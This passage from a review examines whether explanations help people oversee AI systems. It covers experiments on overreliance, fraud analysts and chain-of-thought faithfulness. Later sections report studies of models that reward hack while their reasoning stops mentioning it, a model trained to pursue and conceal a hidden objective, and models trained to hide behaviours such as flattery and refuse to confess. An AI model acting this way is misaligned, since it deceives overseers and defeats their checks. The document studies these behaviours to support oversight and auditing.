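Hullman and colleagues accept that an experiment with random assignment can show that one kind of support led to more correct answers than another, even if participants lacked information. The small average effect Haag found is therefore still evidence about what explanations did in these experiments. It is weak evidence that people cannot make good use of explanations, since many participants may have lacked the information they needed. Hullman and colleagues assessed the studies' designs and did not estimate the effect of explanations, so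 how much better people would do in well-specified experiments is still unknown.

### What average accuracy can tell an overseer

Most of these experiments studied people as users of AI rather than as overseers. In more than 95% of the human–AI systems that Vaccaro and colleagues analysed, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input. Baum and Laux call a person in that role a gate, and an overseer a switch. Berger and colleagues found that only two of the 370 effect sizes involved an AI that carried out its own solution unless a person vetoed it. All 370 came from laboratory or online experiments in which people had one task at a time. These experiments provide little evidence about an analyst who has several jobs and has watched a mostly reliable system for months.

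Accuracy is also a poor measure of oversight when errors are rare. In the earlier example of a system with 100 wrong outputs in 1,000, explanation B helped the analyst catch 80 errors instead of 60 without overriding any more correct outputs. She caught a third more errors, but her overall accuracy rose only from 87% to 89%. If just 10 outputs in 1,000 were wrong, with the same improvement she would catch eight errors instead of six, and her accuracy would rise by only 0.2 percentage points. Most experiments would fail to detect a change that small, though it could matter a great deal if each missed error were a large theft.

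People can even score higher on average accuracy while overseeing a system less well. In the first of these cases, someone who accepted everything would score 90%, more than the analyst with explanation B, but would catch no errors. So an explanation that only made people more trusting could raise their accuracy if the system was usually right. The small average benefit that Haag found could include some gains of this kind, which would be useless for oversight.

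For the same reason, the negative average for synergy does not mean that organisations should remove their overseers. Vaccaro and colleagues point out that rare errors can be extremely harmful in settings such as radiology and bail decisions. Keeping people involved there may be worthwhile if they prevent some of those errors, even when the AI is more accurate on average. Vaccaro and colleagues propose performance measures that weight each kind of error by its expected harm. To apply such a measure to explanations, researchers would have to report missed errors and needless overrides separately.

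## When do explanations help people catch an AI's mistakes, and when do they mislead?

An explanation helps people catch an AI system's mistakes when it gives them an easier or better way to check an output. Many explanations only make the output seem more or less reasonable, so people accept or override outputs regardless of whether they are correct. An average effect close to zero can hide this, because losses on some outputs cancel out gains on others.

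### Accepting more of everything

In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) noticed that earlier studies reporting a benefit from explanations had used AI systems much more accurate than the participants, so people could have gained simply by agreeing with the AI more often. Bansal and colleagues therefore chose tasks on which people and the AI were about equally good. The 1,626 participants either classified 50 beer or book reviews as positive or negative, or answered 20 questions from a law-school admission test. The AI got 84% of the reviews and 65% of the questions right.

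Some participants saw the AI's answer and its confidence, a percentage meant to reflect how likely the answer was to be right. Others saw an explanation as well. For the reviews, the explanation highlighted words that had pushed the AI towards its answer, found using LIME, a widely used attribution method. For the test questions, it was a short written argument for the AI's choice.

On the beer reviews, people were right 82% of the time on their own, 89% when they saw the AI's answer and confidence, and 88% when highlights were added to explain the answer. Explanations made no significant difference to overall accuracy on any of the three tasks. But on the beer reviews and the test questions, people who saw explanations tended to do better than those who didn't when the AI was right, and worse when it was wrong. People had good reason to resist the AI's errors on the beer reviews, because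 they earned an extra bonus for accuracy above 90%, which nobody could reach by accepting every answer.

When the AI was wrong about a book review, however, people with highlights were about 5% more accurate than people who saw only its confidence. Most of these errors were easy for people to spot. Bansal and colleagues suggest that participants who noticed them learned to rely on the AI less. They could have learned this because they got feedback after every review.

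In *Unveiling the hidden layer* (2026), Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues studied the psychology behind this kind of overreliance. Their 200 participants guessed whether each of 12 cars was worth more than $15,000, and could then switch to an AI's recommendation. About half also saw a SHAP explanation of how the car's features had affected the recommendation. The AI was originally 98% accurate, but the researchers tampered with its input so that half of its recommendations were wrong. On average, participants made 1.0 harmful switches, from a right answer to a wrong one, and 0.6 helpful switches.

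Participants who found the AI more transparent also tended to think it more competent and hold it more responsible for the outcome. People who rated its competence and responsibility higher made more harmful switches. Among people who rated these similarly, those who found the AI more transparent made fewer harmful switches. Overall, perceived transparency was associated with slightly more switches of both kinds.

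Explanations could plausibly encourage overreliance in this way, but the experiment is weak evidence that they did. The correlation between seeing explanations and making harmful switches was 0.105, which could easily be chance in a sample of 200. The researchers randomised only whether people saw explanations, and participants rated the AI after finishing the task, so some may have called it competent because they had already followed it.

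### Overriding for the wrong reason

Explanations can also make people more suspicious without improving their judgment. In *Explanations, Fairness, and Appropriate Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Kühl (2022) asked 600 people to decide whether each of 14 short biographies described a professor or a teacher. An AI recommended an answer for each biography and was wrong on six. All six errors followed gender stereotypes, with the AI mistaking three women professors for teachers and three men teachers for professors.

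The researchers trained two models that gave the same answers to all 14 biographies but used different words to reach them. One used words related to the job, such as "faculty" and "kindergarten". The other used words that predict gender, which included "husband" and "wife" but also "dance" and "engineering". A third of the participants saw highlights from the first model, a third saw highlights from the second, and the rest saw none. Both models were simple enough that the highlights accurately showed which words the models used.

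Accuracy was 59.5% without highlights, 56.9% with job-related words highlighted and 58.0% with gendered words highlighted, and these differences were not significant. But participants were 4.5 percentage points more likely to override the AI when they saw gendered words highlighted than when they saw job-related ones, according to McCombs School of Business' *When Should Humans Override AI?* Schoeffer and colleagues found that people who rated the AI as least fair overrode 52% of its recommendations, compared with 31% among those who rated it as most fair. The extra overrides affected correct and incorrect recommendations about equally.

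In signal detection terms, highlighting gendered words lowered people's threshold for overriding the model but didn't change their sensitivity. A participant who saw "husband" highlighted had learned something true and unwelcome about the model. But the model used such words for both right and wrong answers, so the highlight didn't help people tell them apart.

Highlighting gendered words nevertheless improved one measure of fairness. Without highlights, participants mistook 41.3% of the women professors for teachers, but only 21.9% of the men. With gendered words highlighted, the gap shrank from about 19 percentage points to 9.7, because participants made this error less often about women and more often about men. An employer that tracked only the gap would have concluded that the explanations helped people correct the AI's biased errors.

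Job-related words had the opposite effect. They widened the gap, and participants corrected fewer of the AI's errors about men. The AI's reasoning looked respectable, so its stereotyped errors were easier to miss.

A developer deciding whether to use the model at all might still want to know that it relies on gendered words. She would also need its error rates for men and women because, as Schoeffer and colleagues point out, a model can be fair or unfair whether or not it uses gender.

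### Different people, different effects

Cau and Spano (2025), in *The Explanation Scope Does not Fit all*, combined data from two of their earlier experiments, in which 242 people decided on loan or job applications with an AI's help. Some saw which features of the application had influenced the AI, while others saw a more general account of the model, such as a rule. No group went without explanations, so the analysis can only compare the two kinds.

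When the AI was right, people made the correct decision more often if its confidence was high, and also if they saw an explanation of the specific case. In the fitted model, the rate of correct decisions rose from about 49% with low confidence and a general explanation to about 81% with high confidence and a specific one. But the correct decision in these cases was always to accept the AI's answer, so people may simply have become more willing to accept its answers, right or wrong, as in Bansal's experiment.

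For wrong answers with low confidence, the effect seemed to depend on the person's need for cognition, a measure of how much someone enjoys effortful thinking. Among people who scored low, about 28% accepted the wrong answer with a general account and 11% with a specific explanation. Among high scorers, acceptance rose from 17% with a general account to about 24% with a specific explanation. Cau and Spano suggest that high scorers may engage more deeply with an explanation and end up rationalising the AI's mistake.

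The result would be surprising if it held up, but it rests on 133 decisions and a p-value of 0.041. The size of the effect is also unclear, because the published model's coefficients imply acceptance rates of about 81% and 62% for low scorers in the job-screening task, far above the quoted percentages. A bank would need much better evidence before tailoring explanations to its analysts' personalities.

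### Right answers with wrong explanations

A system can reach the right answer and explain it badly. This is a particular risk with language models, whose written explanations may not match how they reached an answer. In *Don't Be Fooled*, Spitzer, Holstein and colleagues (2025) asked 160 people to sort photographs of buildings into three architectural styles. One group of 40 received no help, and three other groups of 40 received the AI's answers alone, with correct explanations, or with incorrect ones. The incorrect explanations pointed to things visible in the photograph but described a different style from the one the AI had named.

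All of the AI's answers were right, so every rejection was a mistake. People given correct explanations rejected 7.5% of its answers, people given no explanations 12.1%, and people given incorrect explanations 14.0%. The difference between having no explanations and having incorrect ones was not statistically significant. People without the AI got 39% of the buildings wrong, so its answers helped a lot even when the explanations were incorrect.

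The researchers later tested what people had learned by having them work without the AI. Those who had seen correct explanations scored 72.5%, compared with 63.3% for those who had seen incorrect ones. Spitzer and colleagues describe this as impaired knowledge, but the difference was not statistically significant, and the second group had still improved since the start. A written task in which participants described each style gave firmer evidence of impairment. People who had seen incorrect explanations did worse on it than people who had seen only the answers.

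If this effect is real, it matters for oversight because overseers use their own knowledge to spot errors. An analyst who spends months reading false explanations of why the system flags payments could form false beliefs about fraud. Nothing would alert her to the problem as long as the flags themselves were right.

*Imperfections of XAI* (Spitzer, Morrison and colleagues, 2025) reports a bird-identification experiment with 136 people. Incorrect explanations affected how much people relied on the AI and how well they did with its help.

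### Professional fraud analysts

Most of these participants were members of the public doing an unfamiliar task for a few minutes. For their 2024 paper *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods*, Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues instead worked with the three professional analysts who review suspicious transactions for a large online retailer. The retailer's model gives every transaction a risk score. It approves most automatically, declines the riskiest, and leaves the uncertain ones in between to the analysts, who can approve them, reject them or pass them to a senior colleague.

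The analysts reviewed 500 real transactions under each of seven conditions. They began with the transaction data alone, then also received the model's score, and then explanations from three common attribution methods in turn. Each explanation listed the six most important features, in red if they pointed to fraud and in green if they didn't. The last two conditions were placebos, one listing features at random and the other listing irrelevant ones, such as the seconds on the transaction's timestamp.

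The researchers measured the harm from wrong decisions in money, as a "percent dollar regret". With the values they chose, the formula comes to

$$\text{regret} = \frac{3\,V_{\text{missed}} + 0.8\,V_{\text{blocked}}}{4\,V_{\text{legitimate}}}$$

where $V_{\text{missed}}$ is the value of fraudulent transactions that the analysts approved, $V_{\text{blocked}}$ is the value of legitimate ones that they rejected, and $V_{\text{legitimate}}$ is the value of all the legitimate ones. The weights include long-term effects, such as customers who never come back. Approving a $100 fraud adds $300 to the top line, and rejecting a legitimate $100 order adds $80.

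| What the analysts saw | Regret (%) | Seconds per case | Accuracy (%) | Fraud caught (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Data only | 9.5 | 79 | 76.6 | 48.6 |
| Data and score | 8.9 | 51 | 82.2 | 49.3 |
| With TreeSHAP | 9.7 | 67 | 81.9 | 38.4 |
| With TreeInterpreter | 10.0 | 66 | 80.9 | 40.5 |
| With LIME | 11.6 | 58 | 83.2 | 38.7 |
| With random features | 9.0 | 56 | 82.7 | 38.7 |
| With irrelevant features | 9.7 | 62 | 81.2 | 29.9 |

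The score made the analysts much faster. Explanations did not significantly change regret, accuracy or the share of fraud caught, and two of the three methods slowed the analysts by about 15 seconds a case. Genuine explanations did no better than the placebos. Yet the analysts were more likely to say they were sure of their decisions with genuine explanations than with the score alone.

By contrast, Sérgio Jesus and colleagues reported in 2021 that explanations significantly improved accuracy in an earlier experiment with the same retailer and the same three analysts. Half of the transactions in their sample were fraudulent, compared with about 15% of the cases that normally reach the analysts. The researchers also counted all errors equally, whatever the value of the transaction, and did not let the analysts pass on difficult cases.

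The share of fraud in the sample can determine whether an explanation reduces or increases errors. Suppose an explanation makes analysts more suspicious, so that they catch an extra 10% of frauds but block an extra 4% of legitimate transactions. In 1,000 transactions, half of them fraudulent, they would catch 50 more frauds and block 20 more legitimate transactions, for 30 fewer errors. If only 15% were fraudulent, they would catch 15 more frauds and block 34 more legitimate transactions, for 19 more errors. But Amarasinghe and colleagues changed several parts of the earlier design at once, so nobody can tell which change mattered most.

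The study's own result is also uncertain. Each condition had 500 transactions, of which about 75 (15%) were fraudulent, too few to rule out a moderate benefit or harm. The conditions came in a fixed order, so practice or boredom may have affected the later ones. The analysts also received no feedback during the experiment, although they told the researchers they learn from it in their normal work. Still, this is the closest test so far of the bank analyst's situation, and it gives her employer no reason to expect that a list of important features will help her catch more fraud.

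### Making an output cheaper to check

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023), in *Explanations can reduce overreliance on AI systems during decision-making*, argue that people decide whether to engage with an explanation by weighing the effort against the benefit. This differs from a common account of overreliance, that people are biased or trust machines too much. They found that explanations reduced overreliance in some situations, and concluded that an explanation does so only if it makes the AI's answer easier to verify.

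The choice can be written as a simple inequality. Checking an output is worthwhile if

$$p \times q \times L > c$$

where $p$ is the chance that the output is wrong, $q$ is the chance that checking would reveal the error, $L$ is the loss from accepting a wrong output and $c$ is the cost of checking. Suppose 10% of outputs are wrong, a check reveals 60% of errors, and each accepted error costs $100. A check is then worth $6 on average. If it takes an analyst 12 minutes and her time costs $40 an hour, it costs $8, and accepting the output is the sensible choice. If an explanation cuts the check to three minutes, it costs $2, and she should do it.

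An explanation can lower $c$ by pointing to something the analyst can look up to settle the matter. If it cites a phone number that the sender shares with an account the bank closed for fraud, she can confirm this in seconds. If it attributes 0.31 of the score to the account's age, she can confirm that the account is new, but she still doesn't know whether the payment is fraudulent and has to investigate it much as she would have without the explanation. Raymond Fok and Daniel Weld, who both worked on Bansal's experiment, have likewise argued that explanations help when they let people verify an answer.

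This account fits the disappointing experiments fairly well. Someone who sees the most positive words in a review still has to read the rest to find out whether it turns negative. The fraud analysts had to read six features on top of the data they already used, and they took longer, which suggests that checking took more effort. In interviews, the analysts asked for explanations that would save time by directing them to the relevant part of the screen. They also wanted to know how the highlighted features had corresponded to past decisions.

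Even a cheap check isn't always worth its cost. As a system gets more accurate, $p$ falls and each check is worth less. If only 1% of outputs were wrong in the example above, a check would be worth 60 cents, and even the three-minute version would cost more than that. The analyst's own $L$ may also be much lower than the bank's, especially if her bonus depends on closing cases quickly.

An easy check can also fail to show whether the AI is right. The closed account with the same phone number might have belonged to a previous owner of the number. If the explanation directs the analyst to the shared number because it is easy to confirm, she may overlook the unusual pattern of transfers that would have changed her mind. The explanation has then lowered both $c$ and $q$ in the inequality, and she may be worse off than she was without it.

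### Showing where the system tends to fail

Another approach is to help people decide which outputs to check. The simplest tool for this is a confidence score, provided the system is wrong more often when its confidence is low. In the experiment by Bansal and colleagues, the AI made eight errors on each set of 50 reviews, and seven of them were in the half where it was less confident. Its error rate was 28% in that half and 4% in the other. A person with time to check only 25 reviews could have looked at most of the errors by choosing the low-confidence half.

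Bansal and colleagues tried to build on this with "adaptive" explanations. Participants always saw highlights that supported the AI's answer, and when its confidence was low, they also saw highlights that supported the opposite answer. People agreed less with the AI when its confidence was low, but their final accuracy did not significantly improve. They still had to work out which of the low-confidence answers were wrong, and the eighth error was among the high-confidence answers, which they had least reason to check.

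A confidence score can also mislead people if it is badly calibrated, for example if far fewer than 90% of the answers with a stated confidence of 90% are right. The model in this experiment was poorly calibrated at first, and the researchers had to correct it using separate data. A bank would have to repeat this correction as fraudsters change their methods, since old data may no longer show where the system goes wrong.

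Users could learn more from a description of the system's weaknesses than from a single number. They might learn, for example, that the system often flags people who have just moved abroad. The experts in the grading workshops asked for something similar when they wanted to know what the AI was good and bad at. Matschak and colleagues recommend informing users about known limits and warning them when an explanation may be imprecise, but they did not test either measure. To write such a description, someone must collect the system's errors and find what they have in common, and the description will leave out any weakness that nobody has discovered.

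### Deciding before seeing the AI's answer

People may think harder about a case if they have to commit to an answer before seeing the AI's recommendation. This is one example of a cognitive forcing function, a design that interrupts quick acceptance of the AI's advice. Another is showing an explanation only when people ask for it. A 2021 paper by Zana Buçinca and colleagues, cited by Cau and Spano, found that such designs can reduce overreliance. They may work best for people who enjoy effortful thinking, although Cau and Spano note that more recent studies cast doubt on whether they are enough even for this group. In one of Cau and Spano's own experiments, where people could request explanations, no type of explanation significantly reduced overreliance.

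Answering before seeing the AI's recommendation does not fully prevent overreliance. In the car-price experiment, all participants gave their own answer first, yet they still made more harmful switches to the AI's answer than helpful ones. The experiment had no comparison group that saw the recommendation straight away, so participants might have accepted even more wrong answers if they had not answered first.

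The main drawback of making analysts decide on every transaction before seeing the score is the extra time it takes. The retailer's analysts took 79 seconds per transaction with the data alone and 51 seconds when they also had the score. Deciding first would probably lose them most of that saving, and they would then spend more time comparing the two answers. This could cancel the benefit for an employer that bought the system to speed up reviews.

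Asking the analyst for a first decision on only some cases, such as those with a high value, would take less time. If the bank chose the cases at random, it could also compare her first decisions with her final ones and with the outcomes, to find out whether the system was correcting her mistakes or leading her to change correct decisions.

### Giving evidence instead of a recommendation

Tim Miller proposed a more radical change in 2023, which he called "evaluative AI". The system would give a person evidence for and against each option and let her weigh it, without recommending an answer. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) 2.0* (2023), a manifesto on open problems in the field, similarly suggests offering several explanations that support opposing conclusions. The hope is that someone who has read a good case for both sides will be less easily persuaded by a weak argument.

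Some of the experiments above tested part of this idea. In one of Bansal's conditions, participants always saw highlights for both the positive and the negative reading of a review. In a pilot study, these two-sided highlights led to less overreliance than one-sided ones, but also slightly lower overall accuracy. In the main experiment, accuracy did not differ significantly between the two kinds of highlights, and fewer people found the two-sided ones useful. The retailer's analysts saw features pointing towards fraud alongside features pointing away from it, and did no better than they had with the score alone.

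None of these is a full test, because the AI still gave a recommendation or a score each time, and people could use the evidence to justify agreeing with it. Without the recommendation, people might read the evidence differently, but they would also lose the help it gives. In Bansal's experiment, the AI's answer and confidence raised accuracy on the beer reviews from 82% to 89% without any explanation, so evidence alone would have to raise it above 89% to be an improvement.

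Evaluative AI also suits an analyst who acts as a gate better than one who acts as a switch, because the analyst acting as a switch steps in only after the system has chosen. She could still look at the evidence against the system's choice, but with thousands of payments a day, she would first need a way to tell which ones to review.

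## Do explanations of language models help the people who oversee them?

The earlier findings mostly carry over to language models. Explanations tend to make people accept more answers, both right and wrong, and they help more when people can check them against something else. The earlier experiments mostly used systems that sort cases into categories. Many of the systems people now oversee are language models, or agents built on them, which can justify even a wrong answer in fluent prose, as the agent in Sharma's fraud experiment did.

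People who oversee a language model may have up to three kinds of explanation. The model can include a justification for the user in its answer. Many models also write out their reasoning before they answer. Specialists can use tools to examine the model's internal activity, which is the numbers it computes while producing text.

### Explanations written for the user

In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) asked 308 US adults eight hard factual questions each, such as whether more than two-thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil. Every question had two possible answers. Participants saw an answer from a fictional language model called Theta, which was right half the time, and then gave their own. Theta's answers came with a paragraph of supporting detail, three links to sources, both, or neither.

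| What came with the answer | Correct answers accepted (%) | Wrong answers accepted (%) | Sensitivity ($d'$) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 67.2 | 78.2 | -0.33 |
| Explanation | 78.2 | 82.8 | -0.17 |
| Sources | 73.4 | 68.2 | 0.15 |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9 | 76.9 | 0.10 |

The last column shows sensitivity, calculated with the earlier formula. Sensitivity starts below zero because Kim and colleagues chose questions that most people get wrong, so Theta's wrong answers often looked more plausible than its correct ones. Explanations made people accept more of both correct and wrong answers, and raised sensitivity so little that the increase could be due to chance. Sources alone improved sensitivity more clearly, because people accepted more correct answers and fewer wrong ones.

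The links led to real pages that were mostly accurate, unlike some links that language models supply, but 189 of the 308 participants never opened one. When Theta was wrong, people who opened a source gave the right answer only 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% when they had sources but didn't open any. Some of that gap may arise because people who open links differ in other ways from those who don't.

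Three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contradicted the answer they were meant to support. One said that more than two-thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil, then put Brazil's population at about 213 million and South America's at about 430 million, which makes Brazil's share roughly half. Visible contradictions helped, but people still accepted 69.7% of the answers with contradictory explanations, compared with 83.3% of the wrong answers with consistent ones. Participants' pay did not depend on their answers.

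Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) did pay participants for correct judgements in a later experiment, reported in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*. They recruited 125 people who had finished high school and gave them problems from a very difficult Indian engineering entrance exam. The participants knew enough science to follow an explanation but usually not enough to solve the problem. Each judged eight answers from the language model DeepSeek R1, half of which were wrong.

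People who saw only the answer accepted 60.4% of correct answers and 54.2% of wrong ones. With an explanation that argued for the answer, the rates were 74.0% and 58.0%. With a two-sided explanation, which argued both for and against the answer, people accepted 67.7% of correct answers and 46.9% of wrong ones, the lowest rate for wrong answers.

This result is encouraging for Miller's proposal to give people evidence on both sides, although people in this experiment still saw the model's answer. But each group had only 25 people, who together judged about 100 wrong answers, so the difference of seven percentage points could easily be chance. In the earlier experiment by Bansal and colleagues, two-sided highlights on reviews did no better than one-sided ones.

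For the bank analyst, the closest equivalent to a source is a link from each statement in an agent's case note to the record it is based on.

### The model's written reasoning

Many recent language models write a long text, called a chain of thought, before they answer. It often reads like a person working through a problem, so readers may naturally take it as a record of how the model reached its answer. Companies often show users only a summary of it.

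A model's written reasoning can omit something that drove its answer. The model computes each word from large arrays of numbers, and information in those numbers can influence the answer without appearing in the text. Training often rewards a correct final answer whether or not the reasoning mentions everything that led to it.

Researchers measure such omissions by asking a model a question twice, the second time with a misleading hint, such as a remark that an expert favours option C. If the model switches to C, the hint probably influenced it, and the researchers check whether its reasoning mentions the hint. *Lie to Me* (2026) applied this kind of test to 12 models and found 10,276 answers that a hint had influenced. The reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of them, with individual models ranging from 39.7% to 89.9%.

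The final answer reveals less than the reasoning. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examined 10,506 hint-influenced answers from 12 models. In 55.4% of cases, the reasoning mentioned the hint but the final answer did not. In another 11.8%, neither did. An overseer who read only the final answers would therefore have learned about the hint in roughly a third of cases, while one who also read the reasoning would have learned about it in 88%.

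That 88% is well above the 69.7% in *Lie to Me*, and part of the gap may come from how each study defined an acknowledgement. When *Lie to Me* compared two ways of judging the reasoning, one model's rate fell from 81.0% to 71.9%, and another's rose from 84.9% to 94.7%. These percentages are best read as rough estimates, and they cover only influences that researchers planted and knew to look for.

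Even imperfect reasoning can be useful to an overseer. Suppose a misleading remark in the customer's file sways an agent's conclusion in 10% of cases, and the agent's reasoning mentions this influence in 69.7% of those cases and never mentions it falsely. If the analyst reads the reasoning and finds no such mention, the chance that the remark swayed the agent falls from 10% to about 3%. If she reads only the final answer, which mentions the influence in about a third of those cases, and finds no mention there, the chance falls to about 7%. Finding no mention is still weaker evidence than finding one, which would strongly indicate a problem.

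### When training changes what a model writes

Overseers can infer even less from a model's silence about something if training has discouraged the model from mentioning it. Google found an example of this in training runs where a model could reward hack, which means scoring well without doing the task as intended, for instance by writing code that passes the tests but does not solve the problem.

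Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run, not part of any production model, that put pressure on the model's written reasoning as well as on the result. The share of reward hacks that the reasoning failed to mention rose from 11.2% at the start to 36.4% by the end. Words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent, while features of solutions that suggest hacking became 26% more common, according to the passage quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026).

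If the number of hacks also grew by 26%, there would have been 126 at the end for every 100 at the start. The number mentioned in the model's reasoning would have fallen from about 89 to 80, while the number left out would have risen from about 11 to 46. Someone who judged the model by its reasoning would have thought it was hacking slightly less, when it was hacking more.

Google compared this with a similar run in which the reasoning was hidden from the training process. In that run, the model mentioned hacking about as often at the end as at the start. This suggests that pressure on the reasoning caused the change, although the comparison covers only two small runs. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes the pressure as accidental and uses the result to illustrate why Google does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

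Such accidents can also happen when a company trains its main models. A forum post, *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, recounts Anthropic's report that a technical error had exposed about 8% of chains of thought to the system that assigns rewards. The error affected three models and went unnoticed for a long time. The figure does not show whether their reasoning became less informative. But since such errors happen, an overseer needs to know how a model was trained before she can judge how much to infer from something's absence from its chain of thought, and a bank that buys access to a model may have no way to find out.

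### Can people find errors in written reasoning?

People can check an answer by checking the reasoning given for it, whether or not that reasoning is faithful. In Palod's study, participants who saw DeepSeek R1's full reasoning accepted 75.0% of its correct answers, compared with 60.4% among those who saw only the answer. The two groups accepted wrong answers at almost the same rate, 54.0% with the reasoning and 54.2% without it.

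These figures don't support Palod and colleagues' conclusion that the reasoning persuaded people without informing them. If it had only persuaded people, they would have accepted more wrong answers as well as more right ones. Their sensitivity works out at 0.57 with the full reasoning, 0.54 with the two-sided explanation, 0.39 with a summary of the reasoning (which is closer to what most users see) and 0.16 with the answer alone. The groups are too small to rank the first two, or even to be confident that either improved on the answer alone.

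People were worse at judging the model's answer when they said the reasoning had helped them understand how the model reached it. They accepted 86.7% of these answers, and their judgements were right 55.8% of the time. When they said the reasoning had not helped, they accepted only 35.6% of answers and were right 66.7% of the time.

The layout of the reasoning also affects how well people find errors, and they do not necessarily prefer the layout that helps them most. Lim, Shin and Hong's *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (2026) had 50 people compare six formats, all generated by OpenAI's GPT-5. Some of the reasoning contained a single error that the researchers had inserted, such as a wrong calculation or a false premise. Participants preferred formats that set out a plan first or divided the problem into parts. But plain step-by-step reasoning was better for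 finding the errors, and the preferred formats led participants to flag correct reasoning as wrong more often. Participants also trusted the preferred formats highly and were less willing to verify them.

An organisation could therefore choose a poor format if it asks its overseers which one they like. A better test would be to insert known errors, as Lim and colleagues did, and see whether overseers find them. This would not reveal omissions, because an overseer can only find an error in something the model wrote.

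All of these experiments concern short answers, but an agent may take hundreds of steps, and the record of its reasoning can be far longer than anyone has time to read.

### Tools that read a model's internal activity

A model can use information without writing it down, so some researchers look for that information inside the model. One tool, the sparse autoencoder, breaks the model's internal numbers down into thousands of features. Many of these correspond to something a person can name, such as government regulation. Another tool, the activation oracle, is a language model trained to describe another model's internal activity in ordinary words. Specialists use these tools to audit a model, which means searching it for behaviour its developers did not intend or do not know about.

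In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues tested whether people could uncover a language model's hidden objective. They trained a model to exploit flaws in the system that scored its answers, and to avoid revealing that objective. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing the objective. The three teams that had the model's training data and its weights, the numbers that training sets, all found the objective. The fourth team, which could only send the model messages and read its replies, did not.

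With only four teams, this is weaker support for giving auditors more access than it looks. If access had made no difference and one team was going to fail anyway, the chance of it being the team with the least access was one in four. The same three teams could read internal activity and had the training data, so the exercise doesn't show how much each helped. Between them, the successful teams used sparse autoencoders, unusual prompts and searches of the data.

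In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) measured how much each tool helps. They built 56 versions of a language model, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or favouring a particular country's interests, and trained the models not to confess when asked. They used an AI agent as the investigator because human auditors are scarce and cannot repeat an exercise once they know the answer. In each run, the agent questioned a model at length and then made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. A run counted as a success if any guess was right. The agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools.

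With ordinary conversation alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The most useful extra tool raised that to 58.0% without using the target model's internals. It used a second language model to write many varied passages for the target model to continue, and gave the agent the results.

Tools that read or alter a model's internal activity had mixed effects. On the models that were easiest to audit, five such tools raised the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on average. On models that had been trained more thoroughly not to confess, they lowered it by three to four percentage points. The agent did worst with a tool that altered internal activity to make the model more honest, succeeding in only 22.3% of runs. With this tool, models often admitted to faults they did not have, so the agent spent its time on false leads.

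Some gains were much larger than the average. For one of the models that were quietly sceptical of AI regulation, the agent found the behaviour in 1 of 16 runs with conversation alone. With a sparse autoencoder it succeeded in 8, because the tool showed features related to regulation and the agent then asked about them. It succeeded in 14 with an activation oracle, and in 15 with each of two tools that work from the outside.

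An auditor has to notice and interpret what a tool shows, as the analyst does with an attribution. One model tended to write the expected test results into its code instead of solving the problem. The sparse autoencoder showed features related to the format of programming contests, a clue to this behaviour, but the auditing agent kept asking general questions about puzzles. Sheshadri and colleagues found that having relevant evidence often failed to improve the agent's conclusions.

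These results may not carry over to people. The agent ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025, and an experienced auditor or a stronger agent might get more from the same tools. The hidden behaviours came from brief, narrow training, which may have made them easier to find than faults that arise gradually in ordinary training. But the comparison is a useful check on the exercise by Marks and colleagues, because it shows that good prompts can sometimes reveal as much as examining a model's internals.

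### Judging one answer and examining a whole model

In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, members of the public spent a little over a minute on each question. They had to decide whether to believe the answer, and a well-written explanation gives people in that position an easy reason to believe it. A professional auditor may spend days on one model, so she has time to treat an explanation as a lead and test it by asking the model new questions. If the explanation is false, she has usually lost some time but has not yet made a wrong decision.

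This fits the view of Vasconcelos and colleagues that explanations reduce overreliance when they make an answer easier to verify. Sources made answers easier to verify for some of Kim's participants. An auditor can verify far more because she can rerun the model as often as she likes and may be able to search its training data.

The evidence of benefit is stronger for specialists with wide access to a model than for people who read a justification beside a single answer. Those readers have been studied much more, in experiments with hundreds of participants. They usually accept more of the model's answers but get little or no better at telling correct answers from incorrect ones. The gain for specialists looks large, but the evidence comes from very few teams. Their success also supports wide access as a whole more than it supports the tools that read the model's internal activity. To find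 out what those tools add, researchers would have to give them to some human teams and not others, keeping everything else the same.

Most overseers will never have days to spend on a model. The bank analyst has only a few minutes per case, but an audit can warn her in advance, for instance, that the agent tends to accept whatever is written in a customer's file about earlier investigations. She would then know which of the agent's statements to check first.

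## What makes a graph neural network harder to explain than a simpler model?

A GNN is harder to explain mainly because the explanation has to cover connections, which are harder to name, change and compare than the columns of a table. But some of the difficulty comes simply from a GNN being a neural network. Longa, Azzolin and colleagues, in *Understanding how explainers work in graph neural networks*, describe opacity as a drawback that GNNs share with most deep-learning models. They see the main challenge specific to graphs as their irregular structure, in which the number of edges varies from node to node.

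### Four models of the same account

Suppose a bank wants to know whether an account opened two days ago belongs to a fraudster. A linear model gives an account 3 points if it is less than a week old, 2 if it has sent more than 5,000, and 1 if the recipient is new. It flags any account with at least 4 points. This account has all 6, and the points explain the flag. To find the fewest facts that guarantee the flag, the analyst adds the points from largest to smallest until the total reaches 4. The account's age gives only 3, but age and amount together give 5, which is enough whether or not the recipient is new.

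A small decision tree checks whether the account is less than a week old and, if so, whether it has sent more than 5,000. The explanation is the account's path through these checks.

An image classifier could check the photo of the identity document the customer used to open the account. Its explanation might be a heatmap highlighting the border of the portrait, where a forger could have pasted in a new face. The analyst can recognise what the heatmap highlights, although she can't confirm it by reading the model, because the network combines the pixels through many layers of learned weights.

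A GNN scores an account using the accounts it has exchanged payments with, and the accounts those have exchanged payments with. The explanation marks some of these accounts and payments, and the person reading it has to work out what the marked ones have in common.

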